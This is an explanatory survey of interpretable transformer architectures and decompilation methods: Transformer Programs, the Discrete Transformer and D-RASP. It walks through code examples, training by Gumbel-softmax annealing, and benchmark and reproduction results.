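In a Transformer Program, an attention head can read only one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, whereas an ordinary head reads a mixture of everything in the residual stream. A learned table of 0s and 1s, with a single 1 in each row, matches each query value to exactly one key value. The head attends to the nearest position that holds the matching key, or to the start marker if no position does. Its output is again one of k values because it copies the value from a single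 position instead of averaging over several.

A head of this kind cannot count, so Friedman and colleagues added numerical heads, which sum the values at all matching positions. In the first layer, the only number available is a constant 1, so the sum is the number of matches. A second-layer head can add up these counts. The results are whole numbers with a known maximum.

An MLP reads two variables and outputs one category. During training it is a small neural network with a hidden layer, which would be hard to read. But two variables with eight values each have only 64 combinations, so the conversion runs the MLP on every combination and records the outputs in a lookup table.

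The last part is a classifier, and its weights remain real numbers. Each value of each categorical variable has a score for every possible answer, and each count is multiplied by a weight. The classifier adds up these contributions and picks the answer with the highest total. The finished program therefore consists of Python code and a table of these scores and weights.

### Training a choice by gradient descent

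Gradient descent makes small changes to weights, but no small change leads from "read `tokens`" to "read `positions`". Trying every option is also impractical, because with eight values per variable, the matching table of a single head can take 8⁸ forms, about 17 million.

Friedman and colleagues therefore give each option an adjustable score and let the network use a blend of the options during training. The Gumbel-softmax function turns the scores z into shares y:

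yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The g terms are random noise, which gives options other than the current favourite a chance. The temperature τ controls how evenly the function spreads the shares. If three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the noise, the shares are:

| Temperature | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
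| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Training starts at a temperature of 3, where a head reads a blend of all the variables and gradient descent can adjust every score. The temperature falls steadily to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, by which time each choice puts almost all its weight on one option. The conversion then keeps only the most probable option for each choice.

A network can lose accuracy as it moves from blends to single choices. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained one to add numbers. After 71 passes through the data, while still blending, it answered 90.5% of sums completely correctly, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14% right. By the end of the training schedule, the final score was 56%. The program matches the final discrete network exactly, but the network that first learned the task may have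 used a method that the program cannot express.

### A complete program

The shortest program that Friedman and colleagues print solves a puzzle about strings such as "b3c4a3c", in which letters and digits alternate. The network must output the digit that followed the last letter earlier in the string, which is 4 here, or "unknown" if the letter is new. The network has two layers with one head each and no MLPs, and it made no mistakes on the test set. With shorter names, and with its long lists of if-statements condensed into tables, the code is:

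```python
def rule_1(q, k):    # q and k are positions
    return k == {1: 0, 2: 1, 3: 2, 4: 3, 5: 4,
                 6: 5, 7: 6, 8: 7, 9: 0}.get(q)

def rule_2(q, k):    # q is a token, k is what head 1 copied
    return k == {"a": "a", "b": "b", "c": "c", "d": "d"}.get(q)

head_1 = select_closest(positions, positions, rule_1)
copied = aggregate(head_1, tokens)
head_2 = select_closest(copied, tokens, rule_2)
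output = aggregate(head_2, tokens)
```

The first head matches each position with the one before it and copies the token from there. With § as the start marker, the example becomes:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | § | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
| `copied` | | § | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

At position 7 the token is "c", so the second head attends to position 4, where `copied` is "c", and copies the token there, "4". If the letter were new, no position would match and the head would copy the start marker, which the classifier can translate as "unknown". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had found the same two-step pattern, called an induction head, in ordinary transformers.

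"The one before it" is a reader's summary of code that has a separate case for each position. The case for position 9 wrongly points to position 0. This is harmless because position 9 is the last in the longest strings, so no later token uses what the head copies there. But the program has no rule for position 10.

### Seven algorithmic tasks

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on the seven tasks below, which Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. Inputs had up to 8 tokens from an alphabet of 8, or 16 tokens for the bracket tasks. The researchers tried several network sizes with five random starts each and reported the network that did best on separate validation data.

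Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues repeated the experiment in a student project, *Learning Transformer Programs even better*. They first used the best model sizes from the original paper, then searched a wider range, with up to four layers, 16 heads and eight MLPs per layer. The table shows the percentage of correct output tokens, and the length of the original programs after an automatic clean-up that merges cases and removes unreachable code.

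| Task | Original | Repeated, same size | Repeated, wider search | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 99.79 | 99.89 | 99.99 | 713 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 160 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 99.67 | 99.99 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 635 |
| Tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 82.39 | 83.14 | 666 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.65 | 99.94 | 892 |
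| Brackets, two types | 99.09 | 99.22 | 99.64 | 733 |

The reproduction confirms the original results, but per-token accuracy overstates how well some of the programs perform. In a 2026 audit, Lee and colleagues found that one program got 83% of tokens right on the frequency task but ranked only 16% of inputs completely correctly.

Training is also less reliable than the table suggests. In *Reproduction Blog*, another student reproduction, Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues reached only 64% on the double histogram with the published settings. When Lee and colleagues trained five networks on an enriched version of that task, all five got more than 99.8% of answers completely right at some point while still blending, but their final scores were 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%. A single result on this task therefore means little, though a researcher can train several networks and keep the best.

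### Longer inputs

Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the seven tasks. The exceptions were the two about histograms, where the built-in counting heads may have helped. The gap widened as the tasks grew. With inputs of up to 16 tokens and an alphabet of 16, it exceeded 50 percentage points in the worst case. Sochirca and colleagues give figures for Transformer Programs that they trained and tested at each size, keeping the number of layers, heads and MLPs fixed:

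| Task | Length 8, alphabet 8 | Length 16, alphabet 8 | Length 16, alphabet 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 99.74% | 62.84% | 42.06% |
| Tokens by frequency | 82.07% | 74.75% | 53.76% |
| Sort | 99.98% | 99.12% | 88.09% |
| Histogram | 99.95% | 99.92% | 99.93% |

Increasing the dataset from 20,000 to 100,000 strings helped only partly, raising the reversal score from 66% to 78% in the middle column but only from 47% to 51% in the last column.

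The failure on reversal is revealing because the task has a short solution. One head finds the position of the end marker, an MLP subtracts the current position from it, and a second head fetches the token at the resulting position. Friedman and colleagues built a network with two layers of one head each, large enough for this solution, and trained it with length and alphabet size both set to 16. From random starting weights, it reached about 24%. They then set the matching tables and the choices of variables by hand and let training find the rest. Two of three runs reached 99.9% and the other 81%. When they left only the MLP's choice of variables to training, all three runs scored about 95%, but when they left only the second head's, the three runs scored between 14% and 20%.

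So the restricted network can express the program, and training can complete most of it but has trouble discovering where the heads should attend. Friedman and colleagues conclude that poor optimization is the main obstacle. The restrictions also rule out some useful steps. For example, the RASP program for sorting attends to every smaller token, which is hard to express when each query value can match only one key value. In preliminary experiments with looser matching, accuracy stayed about the same and the programs became harder to understand.

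Oosterlaar and colleagues tested length generalization by training networks on inputs of up to 10, 20, 30 or 40 tokens and testing them on inputs up to 10 tokens longer. The histogram task lost little accuracy. Most other tasks lost more, though less when the training inputs were longer. Part of that trend may arise because going from 40 tokens to 50 is a smaller proportional increase than going from 10 to 20. But the trend also appeared in the bracket tasks, where the test inputs were always twice as long as the training inputs. Reversal failed even on the longer training inputs.

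This is partly because the code's rules about positions have a separate case for each position, and training never adjusts the cases for positions absent from the training data. Counting needs only rules that match tokens with tokens, which work anywhere in the string.

Oosterlaar and colleagues also introduced an addition task using numbers with one or two digits. Lee and colleagues later found two faults in the code that generated the examples. The code treated a whole answer as one token and limited the second number to one digit, so the early results on addition are hard to interpret.

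### Names and topics in ordinary text

A variable with one value per English word would be far too large, so Friedman and colleagues describe each word by several categorical variables, and training assigns their values. They tested this on named-entity recognition, the task of marking the people, places and organizations in news sentences. The best program described each word with four variables of 32 values each.

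| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

Precision is the percentage of marked names that are correct, recall is the percentage of true names that the model finds, and F1 combines the two. The Transformer Program outperformed the transformer it was compared with, but that transformer was small and trained on the same 14,000 or so sentences. Both models started from ready-made word vectors, and neither had a language model's broad training.

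On four text-classification tasks, the program and the standard transformer scored within three percentage points of each other. A simple statistical model that ignores word order came close to both on three of these:

| Task | Word counts only | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
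| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Topic of news article | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The standard transformer did best on the questions, the only task where a model clearly benefits from using information beyond which words occur. None of these tasks requires the model to generate text.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changes both the training and the heads. As the temperature falls, the method shifts from Gumbel-softmax to a version of sparsemax, a function that can set small shares to exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1, sparsemax gives the first option a share of 1 and the others 0. The categorical heads can also blend the usual matching rule with continuous attention scores, in proportions that depend on how uncertain the match is. The numerical heads add information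 about position to the numbers they sum, so totals can be fractions.

The reported programs are shorter and sometimes more accurate. On the frequency task, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8% and length fell from 1,334 lines to 894, although the new training schedule alone lowered accuracy to 73.6%. On question classification, length fell from 5,520 lines to 827, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%. These "lines" count active rules and operations, so they aren't comparable with the lengths given earlier. The biggest accuracy gain, from 66.8% to 91.8% on the double histogram task, is over a weak baseline, since Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% with the original method.

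Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement. Their implementation of the three changes got an average of 65% of tokens right on the frequency task over five runs, compared with 82% for the original method.

The changes also weaken the link between network and program. The original conversion is exact because every part has a finite list of possible inputs and outputs, but fractions and continuous scores have no such list. Lai-Dang and colleagues say that the extraction method stays largely the same, and the code they print contains only ordinary matching rules. They do not explain how a continuous blend becomes an if-statement, so it is unclear whether their programs still match their networks exactly.

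### How readable the programs are

A Transformer Program is ordinary Python, so standard programming tools work on it. A reader can pause it in a debugger and inspect every variable at every position, whereas in an ordinary transformer they would first have to work out what the variables are. Friedman and colleagues used a debugger to find two heads in a sorting program that work together to carry an early token to later positions and a late token to earlier ones. A simple script can also list which variables each head reads. In the first layer, for example, most categorical heads match positions with positions and copy tokens.

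Understanding the parts is easier than understanding the whole. Another sorting program, about 300 lines long and more than 99% accurate, begins with this rule:

```python
def predicate_0_0(position, token):
    if position in {0}:          return token == "3"
    if position in {1, 2}:       return token == "1"
    if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}: return token == "4"
    if position in {7}:          return token == "0"
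```

At positions 1 and 2, the head looks for a 1 anywhere in the input. If it finds one, the classifier raises the score for outputting 1 at that position. At positions 3 to 6, the head does the same with 4. Small numbers belong near the start of a sorted list, so a match is useful evidence about what to output, but it isn't a step in a sorting method. The classifier produces the correct order only by adding up many such pieces of evidence.

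Some variables in the code also lack meaningful names. One MLP in a double-histogram program returns 4 if a token occurs once and 0 if it occurs more often. These numbers are arbitrary labels, and a reader has to look in the classifier's table to see their effect. In the named-entity program, one value of a word variable covers "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". When a head copies this value from the previous word, the program is more likely to label the current word as a location, which makes sense after "at" but less sense after "Saturday".

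Friedman and colleagues concede that the programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive". They suggest treating the larger ones as collections of functions that a person can interpret one at a time. Oosterlaar and colleagues read the 300-line sorting program and found its logic hard to follow. They could not draw firm conclusions from their own programs either, though they thought more experience with RASP might have helped. Lee and colleagues studied a 2,145-line frequency program with 96 heads and MLPs. They traced one wrong answer to a correct count that the classifier had weighted badly, but they did not work out how the program ranks tokens.

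## The Discrete Transformer: recovering formulas from numerical variables

Apart from counts, every variable in a Transformer Program takes one of a few fixed values. *Weights to Code* introduces a related architecture, the Discrete Transformer, in which every variable is a single number that can be a fraction. "Discrete" refers to the wiring, because by the end of training each part of the network reads one or two specific variables and each attention head attends to one position. An automatic procedure then finds a short description of each part and joins the descriptions into a Python program.

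### Numbers, pointers and small MLPs

At each position, the residual stream starts as just the input number (or two numbers, for tasks with two inputs). Each head and MLP then appends one number, as in a Transformer Program.

Each part uses the sampling method of Adaptive Transformer Programs to learn which variables to read, with the temperature annealed from 10 to 0.1.

An attention head selects one variable as its query and one as its key. Multiplying two numbers is a bad test of whether they match, since 2 × 9 is larger than 2 × 2, so the network first turns each number into a vector. It divides the range of the training data into bins, learns a vector for each boundary, and blends the two nearest vectors. If neighbouring boundaries lie at 0 and 10, the number 3 becomes 70% of the first vector plus 30% of the second. The head also learns a bonus for each distance between positions, so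 it can, for example, give extra weight to the previous position. Once training has sharpened its attention to a single position, the head copies a number from there unchanged.

The MLPs do the arithmetic. Each layer has several small ones, called sub-MLPs, which normally read two numbers and output one. Finally, the network multiplies every number in the stream by a learned weight and adds up the results, so its answer is a number rather than a choice among tokens.

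### From the network to a program

The extraction procedure doesn't try to derive a head's behaviour from its weights. It runs the network on validation data, records where the head looks, and tests two hypotheses:

- **Fixed offset:** the head always looks the same number of positions back. It passes if its average attention to one distance exceeds a threshold.
- **Windowed extremum:** the head looks at the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. It passes if the position it picks usually agrees with the true one.

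A head that passes becomes a line of code such as "copy the number from one position back".

For each sub-MLP, the procedure records inputs and outputs on the same data and gives them to PySR, a symbolic regression tool that evolves a population of formulas. The search is manageable because each sub-MLP has only two inputs.

The procedure assembles the program by starting from the weighted sum at the output and dropping variables whose weights are close to zero. It replaces each remaining variable with its line of code or formula, then repeats this for the variables in that code or formula until only input numbers are left. Extraction takes from a few minutes to several tens of minutes per network.

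### Parity of the last two bits

In one of the tasks, the network must output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The trained network has one layer with two heads and two sub-MLPs. Both heads pass the test for a fixed offset of 1, so they fetch the same number, and only one sub-MLP affects the answer. Slightly condensed, the extracted program is:

```python
def parity_last2(x):
    out = []
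    for t in range(len(x)):
        v0 = x[t]
        v1 = v2 = x[t - 1] if t > 0 else 0      # the two heads
        v3 = 3.57 * (v0 - 0.41) * (v1 - 0.41) - 0.61   # sub-MLP
        out.append(-0.56 * v3 + 0.17 * v0 + 0.10 * v2 + 0.07 * v1)
    return out
```

There are only four cases:

| Current bit | Previous bit | `v3` | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
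| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

Multiplying out the brackets gives roughly 0.99a + 0.99b − 2.00ab + 0.01, where a is the current bit and b the previous one. *Weights to Code* simplifies this to a + b − 2ab, which is exactly the parity of the two bits.

The formula reproduces the sub-MLP's outputs, but the sub-MLP probably computes them differently. A sub-MLP built from ReLUs cannot multiply two varying numbers exactly, and PySR had only four different input pairs to fit. The formula a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) also gives parity on those four pairs, but when both inputs are 0.5, it gives 1, while the product formula gives 0.5. The program is therefore good evidence of which numbers the network fetches and combines, but weaker evidence of how it combines them. The paper distinguishes its own goal of "abstract program recovery" from the "faithful forward decompilation" of Transformer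 Programs.

### Results on the benchmark

*Weights to Code* compares the Discrete Transformer with MIPS on 24 tasks. The Discrete Transformer got a perfect score on 20 tasks, and MIPS did on 21. Both failed on dividing a binary number by 3, checking whether brackets balance, and simulating motion in a magnetic field. The Discrete Transformer also failed on binary addition, the task where MIPS rediscovered column addition.

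The choice of tasks limits what this comparison can show. MIPS failed 30 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark, but only three of those failures are among the 24 tasks compared here. The 24 also omit the parity of the last three bits, which MIPS solved. In a separate experiment, a Discrete Transformer with two layers and two-input sub-MLPs had a typical error of 0.47 on that task, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0.5. It succeeded once each sub-MLP could read three numbers. The two-input sub-MLPs should have been enough, because one can combine two bits in the first layer and another can combine the result with the third bit in the second. Training evidently did not find that solution, much as it failed to find the short program for reversal in Transformer Programs.

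The table gives the trained networks' mean squared errors on some of the tasks. The scales differ, so errors aren't comparable across tasks.

| Task | Type | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the last two numbers | Discrete | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Running total modulo 3 | Discrete | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Binary addition | Discrete, failed | 0.025 |
| Balanced brackets | Discrete, failed | 0.021 |
| Binary division by 3 | Discrete, failed | 0.22 |
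| Motion in a magnetic field | Discrete, failed | 112 |
| Exponential moving average | Continuous | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Free-fall height | Continuous | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Linear drop | Continuous | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Quadratic drop | Continuous | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Damped oscillator | Continuous | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The Discrete Transformer's main advance over MIPS is that it handles continuous tasks. MIPS needs hidden states that fall into clusters or onto a grid, whereas the Discrete Transformer's variables can take any value because PySR fits formulas to real numbers directly.

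The input format makes the cumulative tasks easier than they sound. The network receives the ten input numbers followed by the outputs so far, and predicts the next output. For a running total, it needs only to add the next input to the previous total. The extracted program adds the current number to the one nine positions back, because that is always the distance between the previous total and the next input. On lists of twelve numbers the distance would be eleven, so the program would add the wrong inputs, while MIPS's loop has no such constant. Running parity likewise requires combining only two bits, whereas the transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained had to work out parity from the whole string.

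This layout may explain three of the failures, because in those tasks the previous output doesn't contain everything the network needs to remember. Whether the brackets balance so far doesn't determine how many are open, and one digit of a quotient doesn't determine the remainder. In binary addition, the previous pair of bits and the previous output together determine the carry. The next output then depends on five numbers, but the network for this task had two layers of two-input sub-MLPs, which can combine at most four into one value.

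### Correct formulas that are hard to read

Some of the successful programs are accurate but obscure. For the running total modulo 3, MIPS found `(b + a) % 3`. The Discrete Transformer's program, with repeated terms merged, is:

```python
def next_total(total, x):
    s = total + x
    v3 = 1.25 / (s + 0.59) + 1.05 / (s - 2.53) - 1.69
    return -0.53 * v3 + 0.16 * total + 0.15 * x
```

If `total` and `x` are each 0, 1 or 2, this returns the right remainder to within 0.02, though it is hard to tell from the code that it computes a remainder. PySR apparently had no remainder operation, so it fitted two curves through the five possible sums. The formula fails for other sums. For example, with a total of 2 and an input of 3, it returns about 1.3 instead of 2.

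A formula fitted to samples can fail outside their range, even if its test score is perfect. Lee and colleagues found an example in a Transformer Program that labels each token with the number of times it occurs. The program labeled every sampled test string correctly but output 6 for a string of seven 4s. It had counted to seven correctly, but no training example had 7 as an answer, so 7 was not among its possible outputs.

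### How training and architecture select the program

During training, the network solves its task before its wiring becomes discrete. On five tasks, the researchers tracked the network's error with blended choices and the error it would have if every choice were replaced by its most probable option. The blended error fell first, and the gap between the two closed somewhat later, as the most probable options stopped changing.

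On these simple tasks, the blended solution still worked after the change, unlike in the Transformer Program that Lee and colleagues trained on addition. Annealing more slowly can help. On a task that simulates a mass on a spring, a Discrete Transformer with far more parts than it needed had a training error of 0.0037 when annealed over 25 passes through the data and 0.0000004 when annealed over 100.

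Extra parts also make the program longer, because several heads may learn to fetch the same number. The program for the sum of the last two numbers had 22 lines when extracted from a network with one layer and one head, and 123 lines when extracted from a network with four layers, each with eight heads and eight sub-MLPs. A penalty on the output weights removes much of this repetition. For a network with four layers, each with four heads and four sub-MLPs, it cut the program from 78 lines to 22.

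Changing the architecture can change the algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally fetches the previous number b and computes b + ReLU(a − b), where a is the current number. When the researchers removed all the sub-MLPs, an attention head instead learned to attend to the larger number and copy it.

They also changed what the network could see. In the spring task, each position y follows from the two before it and the current force x:

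yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ₋₂ + xᵢ

When the researchers hid yᵢ₋₁ and yᵢ₋₂, the network found another rule:

yᵢ = −yᵢ₋₃ + xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁

The two rules are equivalent. Applying the first rule to yᵢ₋₁ gives yᵢ₋₂ − yᵢ₋₃ + xᵢ₋₁. Substituting this into the first rule cancels yᵢ₋₂ and leaves the second rule.

The network can also learn an unusual rule without being guided towards one. For an object that moves freely apart from a push at each step, the textbook rule is yᵢ = 2yᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ₋₂ + xᵢ. The extracted program, once its terms are collected, computes about 1.5yᵢ₋₁ − 0.5yᵢ₋₃ + xᵢ + 0.5xᵢ₋₁. A similar substitution shows that this is also correct, but a physicist would have to do the algebra to recognize it.

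*Weights to Code* presents this sensitivity as a kind of control, useful to a scientist who wants a law in a particular form. The sensitivity also means that a program extracted from a Discrete Transformer is poor evidence of how a different network solves the same task.

### Heads that fit no hypothesis

Some heads pass neither hypothesis test, and the procedure treats them as noise. According to *Weights to Code*, every such head in the benchmark either had a negligible effect or was redundant. The paper describes two of them, one in the network for bitwise AND and one in the network without sub-MLPs that finds the smaller of two numbers. Neither head's attention followed a recognizable pattern, but no later part of the network used its output, and the final sum did not include it.

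That is good evidence about those two heads, since a number that no later step uses cannot affect the answer, but it doesn't show that unmatched heads are harmless in general. The researchers also tested two tasks that their hypotheses did not cover. For looking up a value by its key, they added a third hypothesis, that the head attends to the position with the same key. For averaging all the numbers so far, they let the head spread its attention and treated averaging as a separate operation. Both programs were then accurate, with typical errors of about 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0003, but a person had to work out in advance what kind of head to look for. A missing hypothesis should at least be noticeable, because if an unmatched head contributed to the answer, the backward pass would reach a variable that it could not define.

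### The price of a readable architecture

The method works only on networks built for it. Huang and colleagues also work with networks trained on single synthetic tasks, but they use standard transformers.

*Weights to Code* acknowledges that the architecture's restrictions limit what the network can learn. Symbolic regression works only when a task breaks down into steps with a few inputs each, and a head that attends to one position cannot combine evidence from several. Storing each variable as a separate number also loses the compression that superposition provides, which general language tasks will probably need, according to the paper. The benchmark networks had one or two layers, and their inputs were sequences built from lists of ten numbers, except in the tasks the paper added to test other kinds of head.

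## Decompiling ordinarily trained transformers into D-RASP

Some ordinary transformers trained on short inputs still give correct answers on much longer ones, which researchers call length generalization. One explanation is that each has learned a short program that works at any length, without being designed to contain one. Huang and colleagues built a decompiler partly to test that explanation.

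### Short programs and longer inputs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to count from one number to another, so that the input "2 5 >" should produce "2 3 4 5". After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, a network counted almost perfectly at length 100. On addition, similar networks did no better than chance when the input was five tokens longer than in training.

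Their conjecture explains the difference in terms of RASP. A transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs. For example, networks trained on counting sequences of only one length did not generalize at all.

The original RASP language includes programs that a transformer can represent but not easily learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a subset called RASP-L, for "learnable". Its variables are small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions. For example, it cannot halve a position, because position vectors that support halving on 20-token inputs may not support it on 50-token inputs.

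The researchers found short RASP-L programs for four tasks: counting, finding the most frequent token, sorting, and copying a string without repeated tokens. Networks generalized well on all four. They generalized poorly on three tasks without such programs: addition, parity, and copying strings with repeated tokens.

Seven tasks are a small sample, but the researchers also changed some tasks to see whether the results would change as predicted. For parity, they had the network write a running answer after each 1 and added markers to help it keep its place. This version has a short RASP-L program, and most networks trained on strings of more than 35 bits solved 50-bit strings perfectly. For the task of finding the most frequent token, they added written steps that look natural to a person but need a longer RASP-L program, and accuracy fell.

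Huang, Yang and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). They used an extension of C-RASP, another RASP dialect, in which programs count the earlier tokens that meet some condition and compare sums of these counts. For example, "more a's than b's so far" is written #a − #b > 0. The theorem concerns an idealized learner that exactly fits every input up to length n/2 while keeping a particular measure of the transformer's complexity near its minimum. If the extended C-RASP can express the task, then for large enough n the learner is also correct on inputs up to length n. Ordinary training does not minimize that measure, and the theorem does not specify how large n must be. Even so, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes the C-RASP framework as the most predictive account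 known.

None of this proves what a trained network does internally. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that their counting networks follow the expected algorithm, but they don't claim that trained weights are close to those of a compiled RASP-L program. Weiss and colleagues had found that most of their trained transformers did not attend to the positions that their RASP programs select. Finding out what a trained network computes requires extracting the program from its weights.

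### An exact translation

The target language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), replaces RASP's true-or-false selection with the softmax attention of a real transformer. A variable holds a vector at each position. A program starts with two of them: `token` has a 1 in the coordinate for the current token and 0 elsewhere, and `pos` does the same for the current position. Four operations create everything else:

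- `select` gives each pair of positions a score, q(i)ᵀ·A·k(j), where q and k are variables and A is a table with an entry for each pair of their coordinates. A simpler form scores the key alone.
- `aggregate` adds up one or more of these scores, applies softmax over the current and earlier positions, and averages a variable in those proportions.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position, as an MLP does.
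- `project` multiplies a variable by a table to get a score for each possible next token.

Huang and colleagues proved that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded values and no `pos`, expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP. This lets them compare extracted programs with the theory.

In the first layer, the residual stream at position i is E·token(i) + P·pos(i), where E and P are the embedding matrices for tokens and positions. An attention head with query matrix Q and key matrix K therefore gives positions i and j the score

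(E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ · QᵀK · (E·token(j) + P·pos(j)).

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a `select` line with its own table:

| Query | Key | Table | Example of a rule it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | `token` | EᵀQᵀKE | Attend to the same letter |
| `token` | `pos` | EᵀQᵀKP | From a separator, attend to position 1 |
| `pos` | `token` | PᵀQᵀKE | From position 9, attend to separators |
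| `pos` | `pos` | PᵀQᵀKP | Attend to the previous position |

With an alphabet of 26 letters, the first table is 26 by 26, whether the residual stream has 16 coordinates or 256. Rotating the residual stream changes E, Q and K but leaves their product the same. The translation therefore doesn't need to find meaningful directions in the stream, at least until it reaches an MLP.

The head's output splits in a similar way. The program can average `token` and `pos` separately and leave the head's value matrix for whichever later table reads the result. A network with one layer and one head becomes:

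```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
m = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
prediction = softmax(project(token) + project(pos)
                     + project(a1) + project(a2) + project(m))
```

Layer normalization is the only obstacle to an exact translation. It divides by a number that changes with the input, so the score can't be split into fixed terms. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace each divisor with little effect on the network's behaviour. They cite *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, in which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalization from every GPT-2 model with only a small loss in performance. But Baroni and colleagues retrained the models to work without it.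 Huang and colleagues keep the original weights and learn only the constants, so their assumption can fail for a particular network.

### Why the translation grows so fast

Each attention head makes an averaged copy of every variable that exists before its layer. With four heads, one layer turns 2 variables into 10. The researchers also try to split each MLP into separate functions of single variables, which doubles the number to 20. The next layer starts with those 20, and each of its heads must compare every variable with every other.

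| Layer | Variables at the start | Pairs for each head to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 |
| 3 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 |

This is why, of the two networks for finding the most frequent character, the one-layer network translated into 56 lines and the four-layer network into 16,201,616. The four heads in the latter's last layer account for 16 million of those lines. By the same formula, a translation of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than 10³² lines.

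### Pruning and naming

Huang and colleagues never write out the full program. They start with the connections between whole heads and MLPs and give each connection an adjustable gate. When a gate is closed, the receiving part gets a learned constant instead of the usual signal. Training adjusts the gates and constants to minimize

(difference from the original network's output) + λ × (number of open connections).

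The first term is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. The constants that replace the layer-norm divisors are also learned during this training.

A second stage expands the surviving connections into separate paths that lead back to `token`, `pos` or an MLP. A third expands the surviving attention scores into products like the four above. Each stage prunes before the next one expands, so closing one gate early can remove thousands of lines from the later stages. A larger λ gives a shorter program that agrees with the network less often. The researchers try many values of λ and keep the shortest program whose match accuracy is at least 90%.

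The remaining program contains MLPs and tables of learned numbers. The researchers try to replace each with a primitive, a named operation from a small library. For a table, the primitive might be `k==q`, which gives a high score when key and query are equal, or `k==q-1`, which picks out the previous position. For an MLP, it might be a function that keeps only the largest coordinate. The researchers keep a replacement only if match accuracy remains high enough. If no primitive fits a table, further training pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers. If none fits an MLP, a person has to interpret it from examples of its inputs and outputs.

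For the most frequent character, both networks end up with this program:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k), special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means there is no selector, so the head attends equally to everything and `a1` holds the frequency of each token. For the string "obro", with a start marker and a separator around it, the frequency of "o" is 2/6 and the frequencies of "b" and "r" are 1/6 each. The second line turns each letter's frequency into its score. Its `special_op` scores the markers and gives them no advantage, so a marker can't get the highest score. The program agrees with the one-layer network on 99% of inputs and with the four-layer network on almost all of them.

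### Copying a string without repeats

The program for copying is longer, but every operation in it has a name. It comes from a network with two layers of one head each, whose exact translation would have 132 lines by the formula above. The network receives a string of distinct tokens between a start marker (`BOS`) and a separator, and must repeat the string and then output an end marker.

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
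a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q), special_op=(k==BOS))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

For the string "cad", the variables are as follows. The last row shows what the network should output at each step.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
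| `token` | start | c | a | d | sep | c | a | d |
| `a1` | | start | c | a | d | sep | c | a |
| Next token | | | | | c | a | d | end |

Line 1 selects the previous position, and line 2 copies its token, so `a1` holds the preceding token at each position. Line 3 selects a position where `a1` equals the current token. At position 5 the current token is "c", and `a1` is "c" at position 2. Line 4 copies the token at position 2, which is "a", and line 5 outputs it.

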